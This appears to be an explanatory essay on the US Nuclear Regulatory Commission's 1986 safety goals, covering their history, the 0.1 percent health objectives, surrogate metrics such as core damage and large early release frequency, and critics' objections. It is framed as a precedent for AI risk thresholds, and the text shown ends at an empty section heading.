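# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals and their use as a model for AI risk thresholds

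## What did the NRC decide in 1986, and why?

In August 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, published a policy statement on how much risk a plant may add to the lives of people living nearby. The statement contains two qualitative safety goals, one for individuals and one for society, and two numerical objectives for judging whether plants meet them. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying of cancer. Missing these objectives does not in itself break the law. The targets for core damage and early radioactive release that engineers now associate with the goals were added later. Some writers on advanced AI now treat the goals as a precedent for putting a number on acceptable risk.

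### A legal standard without a number

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to write rules that would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. Hossein Nourbakhsh writes in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that it left the agency to use its technical expertise to decide what the phrase meant in practice. The NRC inherited the standard when Congress created the agency in 1974. In *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Solomon and Nelson (1982) wrote that the agency had still never expressed "adequate" or "reasonable" in terms of how often accidents happen and how much harm they do.

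Early regulators had no means of doing so. In the late 1940s the AEC's first panel of safety advisers, under the physicist Edward Teller, relied on distance. Its formula for the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of the plant's power in kilowatts, which came to five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site. The rule soon proved unworkable, even at a site as isolated as Hanford. (The panel became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or ACRS, in 1953, and has a large part in what follows.)

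A list of "credible" accidents replaced distance, and designers had to show that a plant could cope with each one. Engineers call this the deterministic approach. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a plant losing its outside electricity supply, which counted as credible, and a meteor strike, which did not. The line between the two rested on judgement alone. Solomon and Nelson pointed to a further weakness, which is that an accident engineers dismiss as incredible may still carry more risk than the credible ones if its consequences are large enough.

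Attempts to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster had gone badly. In 1953 the statistics director of General Electric, which ran Hanford, proposed breaking a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. After eight months, the company found that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In 1957 the AEC published a study of the worst accident a civilian reactor might have. The consequences were alarming, and the AEC had no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was.

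### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC tried again in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the AEC led a team of more than 50 people for three years, at a cost of $3 million. The NRC published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear power plants. A PRA identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

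The main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). If the plant needs the pumps once in ten years, it will lose cooling this way about once in 100,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. This calculation doesn't hold if a single event, such as an earthquake, breaks both pumps, so analysts have to treat such common causes separately. To find the risk to a neighbour, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by the chance that it would kill that person, then adds up the results.

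Solomon and Nelson list the study's best estimate for a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, as 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At 95 percent confidence, they list 4 in 10,000, which is eight times higher. The study's executive summary gave readers little sense of this spread. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* that some AEC officials had wanted to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, and that the summary presented very low probabilities with unwarranted confidence. Critics attacked the summary, and in 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The Commission accepted their findings, disavowed the executive summary and told its staff to use PRA with caution.

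Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The accident involved both, and PRA came back into favour.

The accident also made the NRC address an older question, how safe a reactor ought to be. In May 1979 the ACRS recommended that the NRC consider quantitative safety goals. It conceded that risk estimates were uncertain and that decisions would often depend on engineering judgement, but thought that numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgement. The President's Commission on the accident and the NRC's own Special Inquiry Group then both urged the agency to explain its objectives and safety philosophy. The NRC replied that it was ready to write an explicit policy, including on the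 trade-off between safety and cost.

### The ACRS proposal of 1980

The ACRS produced the first set of trial goals in October 1980. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit, above which the risk would be unacceptable, and a lower figure to aim for. Solomon and Nelson reproduce the values.

| Risk | Goal | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Significant core damage, per reactor-year | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
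| Large-scale fuel melt, per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Early death of the most exposed person, per site per year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| Delayed cancer death of the most exposed person, per site per year | 5 in 1,000,000 | 25 in 1,000,000 |
| Early deaths in society, per 10 billion kilowatt-hours (weighted) | 0.4 | 2 |
| Delayed cancer deaths in society, per 10 billion kilowatt-hours | 2 | 10 |

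Ten billion kilowatt-hours is somewhat more than a one-gigawatt reactor generates in a year of continuous running. For comparison, the committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant producing that much electricity would kill between 10 and 200 people. The committee's upper limit for cancer deaths equaled the low end of that range.

To reflect an aversion to catastrophe, the committee raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2 before counting it against the limit. A thousand accidents with one death each would count as 1,000 deaths, while one accident with a thousand deaths would count as roughly 4,000. Solomon and Nelson opposed any such weighting. They argued that it counts the indirect harms of a large accident, such as evacuation and lost jobs, a second time if the analyst has already included them.

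The committee wanted operators to keep reducing risk as far as was reasonably achievable even after they met the limits, spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each weighted early death averted.

Many others were proposing numbers at the time. Solomon and Nelson collected about 90 criteria and found little agreement among them. The proposed ceilings on core melt and core degradation ran from 5 in 10 million to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, a 9,000-fold range. Equally plausible arguments could support criteria that were orders of magnitude apart, and people sometimes reached the same number for quite different reasons. The Commission therefore had to choose a figure and defend it, because there was no agreed one in the technical literature.

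### The drafts of 1982 and 1983

After two public workshops in 1981, the Commission published a draft in February 1982. The draft kept the idea of limits on individual and societal risk but dropped the paired numbers and the extra weight for accidents with many deaths. It replaced them with a rule that survived into the 1986 goals, which was that the risk from a plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the comparable risk people already run. The rule applied separately to prompt fatalities (deaths from radiation soon after an accident, which the ACRS had called early deaths) and to cancer.

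Because estimates of an accident's consequences were especially uncertain, the Commission added a guideline that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For improvements beyond the 0.1 percent level, it proposed weighing costs against benefits at $1,000 per person-rem averted. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for its biological effect, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, so 1,000 people who each receive a tenth of a rem receive 100 person-rem in total. Solomon and Nelson used a rule of thumb of one extra death for every 10,000 person-rem, which makes the Commission's proposed figure equivalent to $10 million per death averted.

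The 1983 revision was more cautious. It dropped the societal goal's requirement that risks be as low as reasonably achievable, and it applied the cost-benefit test mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical objectives. It also changed "an individual" in the 1982 draft's objective for prompt fatalities to an "average individual". The Commission put the revised version through a two-year trial, during which the staff could not use it in licensing and nobody could litigate it in the agency's hearings.

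In the trial, the staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found that the two generally agreed, but according to the NRC history, this finding depended on how the staff applied the goals, viewed the uncertainties and weighed other factors. A steering group of senior staff recommended substantial changes. The ACRS agreed with many of them but worried about the direction of the policy, and warned in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis might become the major factor in safety decisions when it ought to be one consideration among several. It also wanted more emphasis on a core-melt objective, and it resisted a staff suggestion that the statement not present the two health objectives as explicit expectations.

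### The 1986 text

The Commission kept the health objectives but removed the core-melt figure and the figure of $1,000 per person-rem. It replaced the core-melt figure with a statement that the agency would pursue a programme aimed at reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would happen at a US plant. It reasoned that such an accident could erode public confidence and destabilise the industry as well as harm health. The Commission also proposed a guideline on large releases of radioactive material for its staff to examine further. Commissioners James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal attached separate views.

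The two safety goals are unchanged from 1983. The first is that individual members of the public should be protected well enough from the consequences of plant operation that they "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risks to society from plant operation should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other societal risks.

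The two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) turn these goals into percentages:

- For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt fatality from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1 percent of the combined risk of prompt fatality from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the combined risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

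For prompt fatalities, "near" means within one mile of the site boundary, where the calculated risk of early death is greatest. The average individual is average in age, other biological risk factors and location. To average over location, the analyst adds up the estimated risks of everyone within the mile and divides by the number of people, so someone living at the boundary may face a higher risk than the average. If nobody lives within a mile, the analyst assumes a person lives one mile away, so that the site does not meet the goal automatically.

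The cancer objective applies to the average risk among people within ten miles of a plant. The drafts had said fifty miles, and the change made the objective stricter, because people forty miles away would receive small doses and lower the average. The Commission chose ten miles because most of the significant exposure would fall within that distance. The ACRS, which had supported the change in 1985, pointed out that the objective measures individual risk, because the result does not depend on how many people the plant affects. A plant with 100,000 neighbours must meet the same percentage limit as a plant with 100, although the same individual risk would mean a thousand times as many expected deaths at the larger site. The QHOs do not include limits on total deaths like those the ACRS had proposed in 1980.

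The Commission chose 0.1 percent by judgement and did not derive it. It believed the ratio reflected both safety goals and was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern because of the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be a significant additional risk. The figure thus marks a level at which the Commission was confident that the added risk is insignificant, but does not specify where added risk becomes significant. The commissioners also insisted that they were discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths, and that they would never regard a death from the operation of a plant as routine or permissible.

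Estimates of risk come as a range, so the Commission had to choose which point in the range to compare with the objectives. It chose the mean, the average of the possible values weighted by their probability. In the figures Solomon and Nelson give for WASH-1400, for example, the core-melt estimate is 4 in 100,000 at 50 percent confidence and 4 in 10,000 at 95 percent, so a reactor could meet the old guideline of 1 in 10,000 at the first confidence level and fail it at the second. The mean reflects the high estimates in the range but is not determined by them alone. The Commission acknowledged that using means did not remove the need to understand the uncertainties, many of which came from a lack of experience with severe accidents, and it asked for engineering arguments to support the numbers.

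### What the goals leave out, and their legal force

The goals cover operating reactors, including their routine emissions. They exclude the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle, whose risks the Commission had considered separately and found small. They also exclude sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material, because the Commission saw no basis for measuring those risks and said only that it intended to keep them very low. The QHOs cover only deaths, and the statement sets no objective for contaminated land or damaged property. In 1980, the ACRS had discussed the loss of an aquifer or rich farmland but found no sound rationale for a limit.

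The policy statement sets goals that are not legally binding. The Commission wrote that the goals do not replace its regulations or excuse any plant from complying with them, and that they are not meant to be the sole basis for a licensing decision, though information developed in applying them may be one factor. The goals are mainly used to test the regulations themselves. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper by the NRC's chief staff officer, described the 1986 statement as "not a regulation" but an influence on regulatory actions, chiefly through the guidelines the agency uses when it considers ordering changes to existing plants.

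Adequate protection remained separate from the safety goals and still had no numerical definition. In 1989 the ACRS argued for an indirect link, in which the NRC would judge its regulations as a whole by whether the plants licensed under them, as a class, met the safety goals. The Commission replied in 1990 that it determines adequate protection case by case, for a particular plant at a particular site, while the safety goals are for generic use. It saw no need for a general definition of adequate protection or an amendment linking the two.

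## How does 0.1 percent become a target an engineer can use?

An engineer cannot compare a plant with a percentage until someone supplies the risks that people already face. The NRC has historically put the average American's risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 per year, and the risk of dying of cancer at about 2 in 1,000 per year. Multiplying each by 0.001 turns the two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) into annual risks:

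- For prompt death, 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ per year, or 1 in 2 million.
- For cancer death, 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ per year, or 1 in 500,000.

(In this notation 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 10,000, 10⁻⁵ is 1 in 100,000, and so on.)

The baselines are old. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, traces both to earlier NRC research called *A Risk Comparison*. The accident figure reflects the leading causes of death in the mid-1970s, and motor vehicles accounted for about half of it. The cancer figure was rounded up from 1.8 in 1,000.

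Both risks have since changed. Accidental deaths rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses, and White doubts that overdoses are accidents Americans "generally" face. Cancer deaths fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to about 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022. An added risk of 2×10⁻⁶ is therefore now about 0.14 percent of the average American's cancer risk, and about 0.22 percent for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, whose cancer death rate is lower. White calls a baseline of 1.5 to 2 in 1,000 conservative because it covers every group, but a higher baseline lets a plant add more risk, so it protects most groups less. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in accident estimates, such as the eightfold spread for a core melt in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

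Both figures appear in NEI 18-04, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, issued in 2019 for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The NRC endorsed the method, with clarifications, in 2020. A developer adds up the risks from all the accident sequences in the plant's safety case. According to the NRC history, the average risk of early death within a mile of the plant's boundary must not exceed 5×10⁻⁷ per plant-year, and the average risk of fatal cancer within ten miles must not exceed 2×10⁻⁶. A chart in the guidance also uses 5×10⁻⁷, but there it is the frequency of an accident that would give someone at the boundary a dose of 750 rem, not a risk of death. The NRC has cautioned that this point does not directly represent the QHOs.

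### Why regulators wanted surrogates

A full comparison with the QHOs requires a three-level probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). At Level 1 the analyst estimates how often accidents damage the core, at Level 2 how much radioactive material escapes, and at Level 3 how the release affects people.

Level 3 depends on many things outside the plant. *Calculations in Support of a Potential Definition of Large Release* (Hanson, Davis and Mubayi, 1994) modelled one evacuation in which people set off 1.9 hours after the warning and travelled at 5.9 miles per hour, and another in which they set off after six hours and travelled at 2.5 miles per hour. Wind, rain and population density matter too. An early evacuation can sometimes make things worse, because people travel along with the radioactive plume. A plant's owner controls none of this, and in 1996 the ACRS told the NRC that relying on the QHOs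 alone for routine decisions about individual plants was impractical. The NRC therefore uses surrogates, which are easier-to-calculate quantities that stand in for the health objectives.

The ACRS had worked out where surrogates would fit in May 1987, after it found the staff's first plan for implementing the policy unsuitable. It proposed a hierarchy of four levels:

1. The two qualitative safety goals.
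2. The two QHOs.
3. A large accidental release less than once in a million reactor-years (10⁻⁶).
4. Objectives for the plant itself, including a core melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴) at all but a few existing plants, and less than one chance in ten of a large release once the core has melted.

The committee also wanted an objective for how well a plant is run, because PRAs mostly reflected the plant's design, but it left that objective for later. The Commission later told the staff to treat the quality of operation as a major source of uncertainty instead.

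The staff proposed a similar hierarchy in March 1989 in SECY-89-102, a formal paper to the Commission, and the Commission replied with a memorandum in June 1990. The ACRS had said that each lower level should be simpler than the level above it, consistent with it, and not so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The large release guideline turned out to be strict enough to amount to a new policy.

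### The large release guideline

In 1986, the Commission proposed to its staff a large release guideline with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, much as the ACRS had suggested that April. The Commission did not say how large a release had to be to count.

In 1989 the staff proposed counting a release as large if it could cause an early death offsite. Under this definition, the same release could be large at one site and not at another, depending on who lived nearby and which way the wind blew. The Commission asked for a definition based only on the release itself. It accepted that the guideline was stricter than the QHOs but believed the gap was within a factor of ten.

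An NRC staff paper lists several other candidates, including a dose at the site boundary, such as 25 rem, and a release of some percentage of the core's radioactive inventory. Another was any accident that combined severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system and an early failure of the containment, the strong building around the reactor. In 1990 the staff settled on a release big enough to cause one or more prompt deaths at a representative site, but did not yet specify the amount.

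Hanson and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory did calculations to help fill it in. They took earlier estimates of accident releases from six US plants and applied them to an imaginary site with unfavourable weather. They then adjusted the timing, the reactor's power or the amount released until their computer model predicted an average of one early death. Many different releases met this condition. A small, early release might kill one person if the evacuation was slow, and so might a large, late release even if the evacuation was prompt.

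The calculations also showed how strict the guideline was. In one case, 1,000 people live on each square mile, so roughly 5,000 live within a mile of the boundary. If a release kills one of them, each person's risk of dying in it is about 2×10⁻⁴. If such a release happens once in a million reactor-years, each person's annual risk is 2×10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or 2×10⁻¹⁰. The QHO for prompt death is 5×10⁻⁷, which is 2,500 times higher.

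The gap is so wide because the staff had defined "large" in terms of a single death, while the QHO concerns the average risk to each neighbour. For a far worse release that killed 3 percent of the people within a mile, the guideline would be about 17 times stricter than the QHO.

In May 1993, the staff concluded in SECY-93-138 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude more conservative than the QHOs. The NRC (1998) later described it more mildly as "significantly more restrictive". The staff asked to stop work, and the ACRS agreed, reasoning that a definition would either replace the existing safety goals or be redundant if it matched the QHOs. The Commission ended the effort in June 1993, nearly seven years after it had proposed the guideline.

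### Core damage, containment and early release

In its 1990 memorandum, the Commission called a core damage probability of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules meant to prevent accidents. The benchmark limits core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. The Commission had removed almost the same figure from the policy statement four years earlier and did not restore it. It said such objectives could guide the staff, but the NRC should not impose them as requirements because PRA results were still too uncertain.

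For new designs that improved on existing reactors, the Commission also accepted a conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) of 0.1, meaning that the containment should fail in no more than one in ten accidents that damage the core. The ACRS liked the pairing because it prevented a designer from relying on a well-protected core and neglecting the containment.

The CCFP can rise when a reactor becomes safer, a problem the Commission asked its staff to guard against. Suppose a reactor would have ten core damage accidents in 100,000 years of operation, and the containment would fail in one of them, giving a CCFP of 0.1. If the designer prevents five of the accidents that the containment would have survived, the reactor is safer, but the containment fails in one accident out of five and the CCFP rises to 0.2. A designer who cared only about the ratio would have no reason to make the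 improvement. The Commission was willing to consider an engineering test in place of the ratio, and in 1993 it approved one for use alongside the CCFP in some newer designs. Under this test, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents.

Reviews of new reactors continued to use the large release frequency (LRF), even though nobody had defined a large release. General Electric, for example, chose a dose threshold that it considered much less than large, rather than defining the term, and showed that its advanced boiling-water reactor design met that threshold. In 2012 the Commission decided that new plants should switch from LRF to another measure by the time they first load fuel, and stop using LRF and conditional containment failure probability (CCFP) after that.

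That other measure is the large early release frequency (LERF), which counts only large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, introduced the term in a 1995 guide. The definition covers a containment failure that is big enough to let out the building's contents within an hour and happens before molten fuel breaches the reactor vessel or within four hours afterwards. It also covers accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment. In both cases the release must be "unscrubbed", meaning that nothing such as a pool of water has filtered it. An analyst can apply this definition without knowing who lives nearby, so it avoids the problem that had made the large release guideline unworkable.

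The NRC staff adopted LERF in June 1997, in draft guidance that became Regulatory Guide 1.174. The LERF guideline was 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, alongside the CDF guideline of 10⁻⁴. The staff had estimated from existing PRAs that a LERF of 10⁻⁵ would ensure that a plant met the prompt-death objective "without undue conservatism". This guideline is ten times looser than the 10⁻⁶ that the Commission had proposed for large releases in 1986. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ has a LERF of 10⁻⁵ if its containment fails early in one out of ten core damage accidents (10⁻⁴ × 0.1).

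Travers (2000) argues in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that LERF is practical because it avoids the uncertainties of a Level 3 calculation and depends on things the plant's owner controls.

### Checking the surrogates against the health objectives

A surrogate is only useful if a plant that meets it also meets the health objective it stands in for. With a LERF of 10⁻⁵, the risk of prompt death stays within 5×10⁻⁷ if an average neighbour has no more than a 5 percent chance of dying in a large early release (5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵). With a CDF of 10⁻⁴, the cancer risk stays within 2×10⁻⁶ if an average person within ten miles has no more than a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer from a core damage accident (2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴).

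The NRC estimated these chances in an appendix to its *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007), using a Level 3 PRA of one plant, Surry in Virginia. The estimates, which White works through, are 3 percent for prompt death and 0.4 percent for cancer, so both surrogates pass.

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Health objective, per year | 5×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁶ |
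| Surrogate, per reactor-year | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |
| Highest chance of death that still meets the objective | 5% | 2% |
| NRC estimate of that chance, from Surry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting risk to an average neighbour, per year | 3×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁷ |
| Surrogate value that would only just meet the objective | 1.67×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁴ |

The NRC rounded the values in the last row down to get 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The core damage figure cannot have come from this calculation, because the ACRS and the Commission were already using 1 in 10,000 for core melts in the early 1980s. The calculation shows that the figure they were using is strict enough.

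White argues that it is far stricter than it needs to be. The staff assumed that a single, very severe accident sequence accounts for all the risk. At Surry, the sequence behind the 3 percent figure contributes only 8 percent of the risk of prompt death, and the one behind the 0.4 percent figure contributes 0.2 percent of the cancer risk. Weighting the six early releases in White's table by frequency gives an average chance of prompt death of about 0.9 percent, less than a third of the NRC's 3 percent.

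For cancer, the staff also assumed that every core damage accident leads to a large, unmitigated release. A reactor with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ would therefore meet the cancer objective even if its containment never worked. This is consistent with a warning in Travers's paper that a CDF of 10⁻⁴ could be more restrictive than the QHOs for most plants. For these plants, the surrogate in effect adds a goal of preventing core damage whether or not anyone outside the plant would be hurt.

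The margin on LERF is much smaller. The estimate is 3 percent and the maximum is 5, so the estimate could be wrong by less than a factor of two before exceeding the limit. A plant with more people close to the boundary or a slower evacuation could eliminate that margin. White expects that other plants' data would give different values.

### Using the numbers in decisions

The NRC uses the surrogates when it considers a backfit, which is a new requirement for a plant that already has a licence. Under the agency's backfit rule, as Travers describes it, the NRC must require any change that is necessary for adequate protection. It may order a change that goes beyond adequate protection only if the change would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. Changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing rules are exempt from this test.

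The Commission has never set a threshold for "substantially", but the staff screen proposals against the safety goals under guidelines from 1995. They treat a cut of 10⁻⁴ or more in mean CDF as clearly substantial. If a design flaw gives a group of plants a CDF of 3×10⁻⁴ and a repair would bring it down to 10⁻⁴, the cut is 2×10⁻⁴. The repair passes the screen, and the staff then weigh its costs and benefits, counting radiation doses out to 50 miles. A repair that lowered the CDF from 2×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ would halve it, but a cut of only 10⁻⁵ would not clearly qualify. The staff look harder at cases in which the containment has more than a one in ten chance of failing early or being bypassed. They can also use qualitative arguments where the estimates are weak, as they often are for external events such as earthquakes.

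A plant whose CDF is already below 10⁻⁴ cannot lower it by 10⁻⁴, so the benchmark also gives the staff a rough stopping point. This fits the 1990 memorandum, in which the Commission described the safety goals as guidance on "how far to go" when proposing safety improvements.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers the opposite case, in which a plant's owner asks to change its licence, for example to test a piece of equipment less often. Under the 1997 guidelines, the owner of a plant with a CDF above 10⁻⁴ or a LERF above 10⁻⁵ should propose only changes that do not raise that figure. The draft marked LERFs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for management attention, and the staff thought this band preserved the intent of the old large release guideline.

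According to an NRC transcript, ACRS member George Apostolakis recalled in 2009 that every request must satisfy five principles as well as the numerical targets for changes in CDF and LERF. One principle is that a plant should keep several independent layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on a single calculation. The guide also tells analysts to consider both the uncertainty in the inputs and what their models may have left out.

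In 1990, the Commission reserved the safety goals for generic use, but with Regulatory Guide 1.174 it later approved using numbers based on those goals for individual plants.

### Reactors that do not use ordinary water

The surrogates are based on how accidents unfold in large light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and make up the current US fleet. Their fuel is solid, serious accidents begin when it overheats, and a containment building stands between the damaged core and the public. The estimates of 3 percent and 0.4 percent assume the amount of radioactive material in a large reactor.

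For other designs, CDF can overstate or understate the risk to a plant's neighbours. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, so damage to its core may be much less dangerous, and a CDF limit of 10⁻⁴ would then be needlessly strict. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so core damage is hard to define. A plant may also hold radioactive material outside the core, which CDF doesn't cover. The Commission anticipated part of the problem in 1990, when it said that the lower-level objectives might differ between classes of reactor. It expected the large release guideline to apply to all of them, but in 1993 it gave up trying to define a large release. Stein (2022), of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that supports nuclear power, told the NRC that CDF and LERF are not "technology-inclusive" because of such differences between designs.

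Developers who follow NEI 18-04 deal with this by returning to the QHOs, which apply to any reactor because they concern people, not equipment. They must then do the Level 3 calculation that the surrogates were meant to avoid. The NRC staff drafted a shortcut for designs with very low risk, the *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Methodology*. Instead of doing a full PRA, the developer would analyse an accident at least as bad as any the plant could plausibly have, make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk, and compare it with the QHOs. White reports that in 2024 the Commission dropped this option, along with the framework it belonged to, from its proposed rules for advanced reactors.

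## Have the goals worked, and what do critics say?

US plants have generally done well against the two quantitative health objectives (QHOs), though every result is an estimate. The main test is the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, which covers all three levels of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for five plants: Surry in Virginia, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. Where the analysts lacked data, expert panels supplied a range of possible values and a probability for each. The estimated risks from accidents that begin inside the plant were below both QHOs at all five.

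The ranges around these estimates are wide. In the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses*, the third part of the study, the 95th percentile for core damage frequency (CDF) is 10 to 100 times the 5th. Grand Gulf's median was about 1 in a million per reactor-year, but its 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000. The analysts advised caution with any figure below 1 in 100,000, because they had left out some types of accident that could make the true frequency higher. They estimated the risk from fires and earthquakes at only two of the five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom.

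They also thought that comparing one number with a goal was too simple, and preferred to ask how much of the range of risk estimates lies below the goal. If the median equals the goal, there is a 50 percent chance that the plant meets it. The Commission had chosen the mean in 1986, which gives a yes or no answer but doesn't show how close the result was.

Surry had also been in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, so the NRC could see how the plant's estimates had changed over 15 years. Analysts had since learned that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small coolant leaks tenfold. The plant's owner had also connected several safety systems of the site's two reactors, so that each reactor could use the other's. The estimated CDF fell overall, because these connections lowered it by more than the seal failures raised it. Station blackout,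 in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, replaced a leak as the most important accident.

In June 1990, six months before the final report, the Commission wrote that a sample of plants did better than the QHOs required. It added that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". Other possible explanations include that the objectives were easy to meet or that the risk estimates were too low, and critics have argued for both.

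A later project, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, produced even lower figures. The NRC began it in 2007 and used Surry and Peach Bottom to represent the two main types of US reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences*, the draft report put immediate deaths at "essentially zero" and the risk of fatal cancer millions of times below the general risk of dying of cancer. The QHO for cancer is one thousandth of that general risk, so the result was thousands of times below the objective. The result covers only the accidents the researchers chose to analyse, not everything that could go wrong at a plant.

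### An arbitrary percentage

Commissioner Frederick Bernthal objected in 1986 that the 0.1 percent figure was arbitrary. The Commission had chosen the figure by judgement and had little to say against his objection.

The exact percentage hardly matters when results are as low as the later project's, because the plants would also have met an objective of 0.01 percent. It matters more for the surrogates. If the Commission had chosen 0.05 percent, the limit for prompt death would be 2.5×10⁻⁷ per year. A plant at the guideline for large early release frequency (LERF), 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, would then meet the objective only if an average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release were at most 2.5 percent. The NRC's estimate for Surry is 3 percent, so the agency would have needed a stricter guideline.

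### A plant in Central Park

Bernthal also pointed out that a plant in New York's Central Park could in theory pass, because the QHOs limit only the risk to each person. If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant that just meets the cancer objective of 2×10⁻⁶ per year, the expected toll is one death every ten years (50,000 × 2×10⁻⁶ = 0.1 per year). The plant would still pass if 5 million people lived there, although the expected toll would be ten deaths every year.

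The NRC staff returned to this problem in 2000. Travers acknowledged that the agency's usual calculation does not directly consider overall societal risk, but recommended no change because the qualitative goals define a plant's risk as an addition to other risks, and a percentage is consistent with that. The staff do add up doses across the whole population within 50 miles when they weigh the costs and benefits of a new requirement. This total helps them decide what to change at a plant, but not whether the plant should be there.

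The NRC has instead dealt with location through its siting rules, which have long favored areas with few people. A rule it proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep that preference but allow reactors in denser areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The agency has not yet written guidance for these assessments. The QHOs will be of little help with them, for the reason Bernthal gave.

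### Containment and future plants

Commissioner James Asselstine wanted the 1986 statement to include a standard that the containment building should fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. The ACRS had similarly warned in 1985 that the policy might give too little weight to defence in depth, the practice of keeping several layers of protection in case one fails.

In 1990 the Commission set a target that containment should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents, but only for improved new designs. For other plants, the guideline on large early release frequency (LERF) doesn't limit containment failure separately, because LERF combines the chance of core damage with the chance that the containment fails. A reactor with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year meets the LERF guideline of 10⁻⁵ per year even if its containment fails early every time.

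Asselstine also thought that the Commission had fitted the goals to existing plants, and that the next generation should meet stricter ones. Within the industry, the Electric Power Research Institute and General Electric both aimed for a CDF of 10⁻⁵ in new designs, a tenth of the NRC's benchmark. The institute also wanted the dose to a person half a mile away to stay below 25 rem in any accident more frequent than 1 in a million per reactor-year.

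In 1990 the Commission applauded these targets but refused to make them requirements. It relied instead on its stated expectation that new designs would be safer than old ones. According to the NRC history, risk estimates for new designs are now at least ten times lower than those for operating reactors. Designers made this improvement without a stricter federal goal, but the policy statement does not require future designers to do the same.

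### Estimates that leave things out

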